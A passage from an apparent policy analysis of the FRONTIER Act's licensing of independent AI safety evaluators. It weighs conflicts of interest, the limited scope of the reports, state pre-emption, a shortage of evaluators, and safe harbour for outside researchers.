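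The public might also read too much into a licence. Fathom compares the trust that AI needs with the UL mark on a toaster, which people accept as proof of a safety test. It concedes that a toaster behaves much the same from day to day, while an AI system may not. The UL mark also applies to the product, whereas the bill would license the evaluator. A sales team could still make "assessed by a federally licensed IVO" sound like federal approval of the model.

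The bill offers some protection against this, because anyone could compare the advertisement with the published report, including its scope and limits. But the developer publishes the summary that most people would read, and the bill's express bans on misleading statements cover only other documents. The bill also has no equivalent of the ISO rule against implying that a certifier has approved a product. The Federal Trade Commission might still bring a deception case against a developer, as it did against TRUSTe.

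Readers could also overlook how narrow the report's scope is. An IVO would assess only catastrophic risks, so a favourable report would give no assurance about whether a model advises users to harm themselves or treats job applicants unfairly, even though the ordinary meaning of "safe" covers both. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or miss the most consequential ways risks arise.

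### Who chooses and pays

Under the bill, each developer would choose its own IVO and, presumably, pay it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is a central flaw, because an IVO's income would depend on the companies it is supposed to criticise. Plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their certified auditors, and the auditors' reports became much more accurate after researchers ended this arrangement.

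King expects competition to encourage excellence, because no developer would want an IVO that was known to be slow or incompetent, or that charged more than others. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also favours a competitive marketplace of licensed organisations, with government setting the safety outcomes. But a lenient IVO could also be fast, professional and cheap, so without frequent rechecks this competition would reward the evaluators that found the fewest problems.

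The bill tries to limit capture, meaning undue influence by the industry over its evaluators. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and audit their own staff's independence, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the IVOs' independence. However, while the bill forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, its section on IVOs has no such ban, which leaves this important safeguard to regulation. The bill also doesn't limit how long an IVO can keep the same client.

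LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a stronger reason to find out the truth than an immune IVO, which would lose only its licence. But insurers must first price the risk, and an opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that they cannot yet do so because they have no trusted outside assessments. The two approaches could work together if insurers commissioned or chose the IVOs, although insurers would find a hidden disposition as hard to detect as anyone else would.

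LawAI reports that Connecticut has created a pilot that lets it approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed in 2026. Both schemes would reward developers for getting a favourable certificate, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to be assessed and gives them no legal shield.

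The federal bill might end such experiments early. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for auditing catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. A mistake in the federal licensing system would then matter more, because no state could require a stricter audit.

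### Scarce evaluators and unlicensed critics

Few organisations could apply for a licence now. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the field as relatively new, with few outside organisations working in it. The Washington Examiner article credits small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that evaluators' funding is precarious, which puts them at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

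The Fortune article replies that the Act would create the profession by giving engineers and auditors a reason to leave AI companies for independent work. Steady, compulsory demand could well do that. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while staying responsible for the whole, so a group that is good at one kind of test can contribute without building a complete auditing firm. But people who have recently left a developer, perhaps with shares in it, may struggle to meet the requirement of independence from the industry.

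The timetable could worsen the shortage of evaluators. A one-year countdown begins for all the very large developers as soon as the Under Secretary licenses one IVO, even if it has capacity for only one client. The developers could end up competing for one or two firms, and the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke a licence because no one else could take over the work. In Europe, stricter rules for medical certifiers contributed to a backlog so long that governments extended the old certificates. The threat of revocation would be more believable if the countdown started only when several IVOs had enough capacity between them.

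Licensing could also weaken unlicensed critics. Only IVOs would have a legal right to ongoing access for judging whether a developer's safety rules are adequate. A developer could turn away an unwelcome outside researcher by saying that a licensed body was already doing the work. The bill would not forbid unlicensed critics to test models or publish their findings, and unlicensed firms could still carry out compliance audits.

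Independent AI researchers already have less legal protection than people who look for flaws in ordinary software. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies would not punish good-faith testing. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators broad immunity but unlicensed ones no safe harbour.

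The bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the office would have to review only developers' reports and could ignore the rest. That is a poor choice for a system that depends on someone noticing when an IVO has made a mistake. Doctors, not the certifier, raised the alarm about PIP's implants. If the bill required the office to review credible reports from outsiders and gave the researchers who make them a safe harbour, the Under Secretary would have evidence that neither the developer nor its IVO had chosen.
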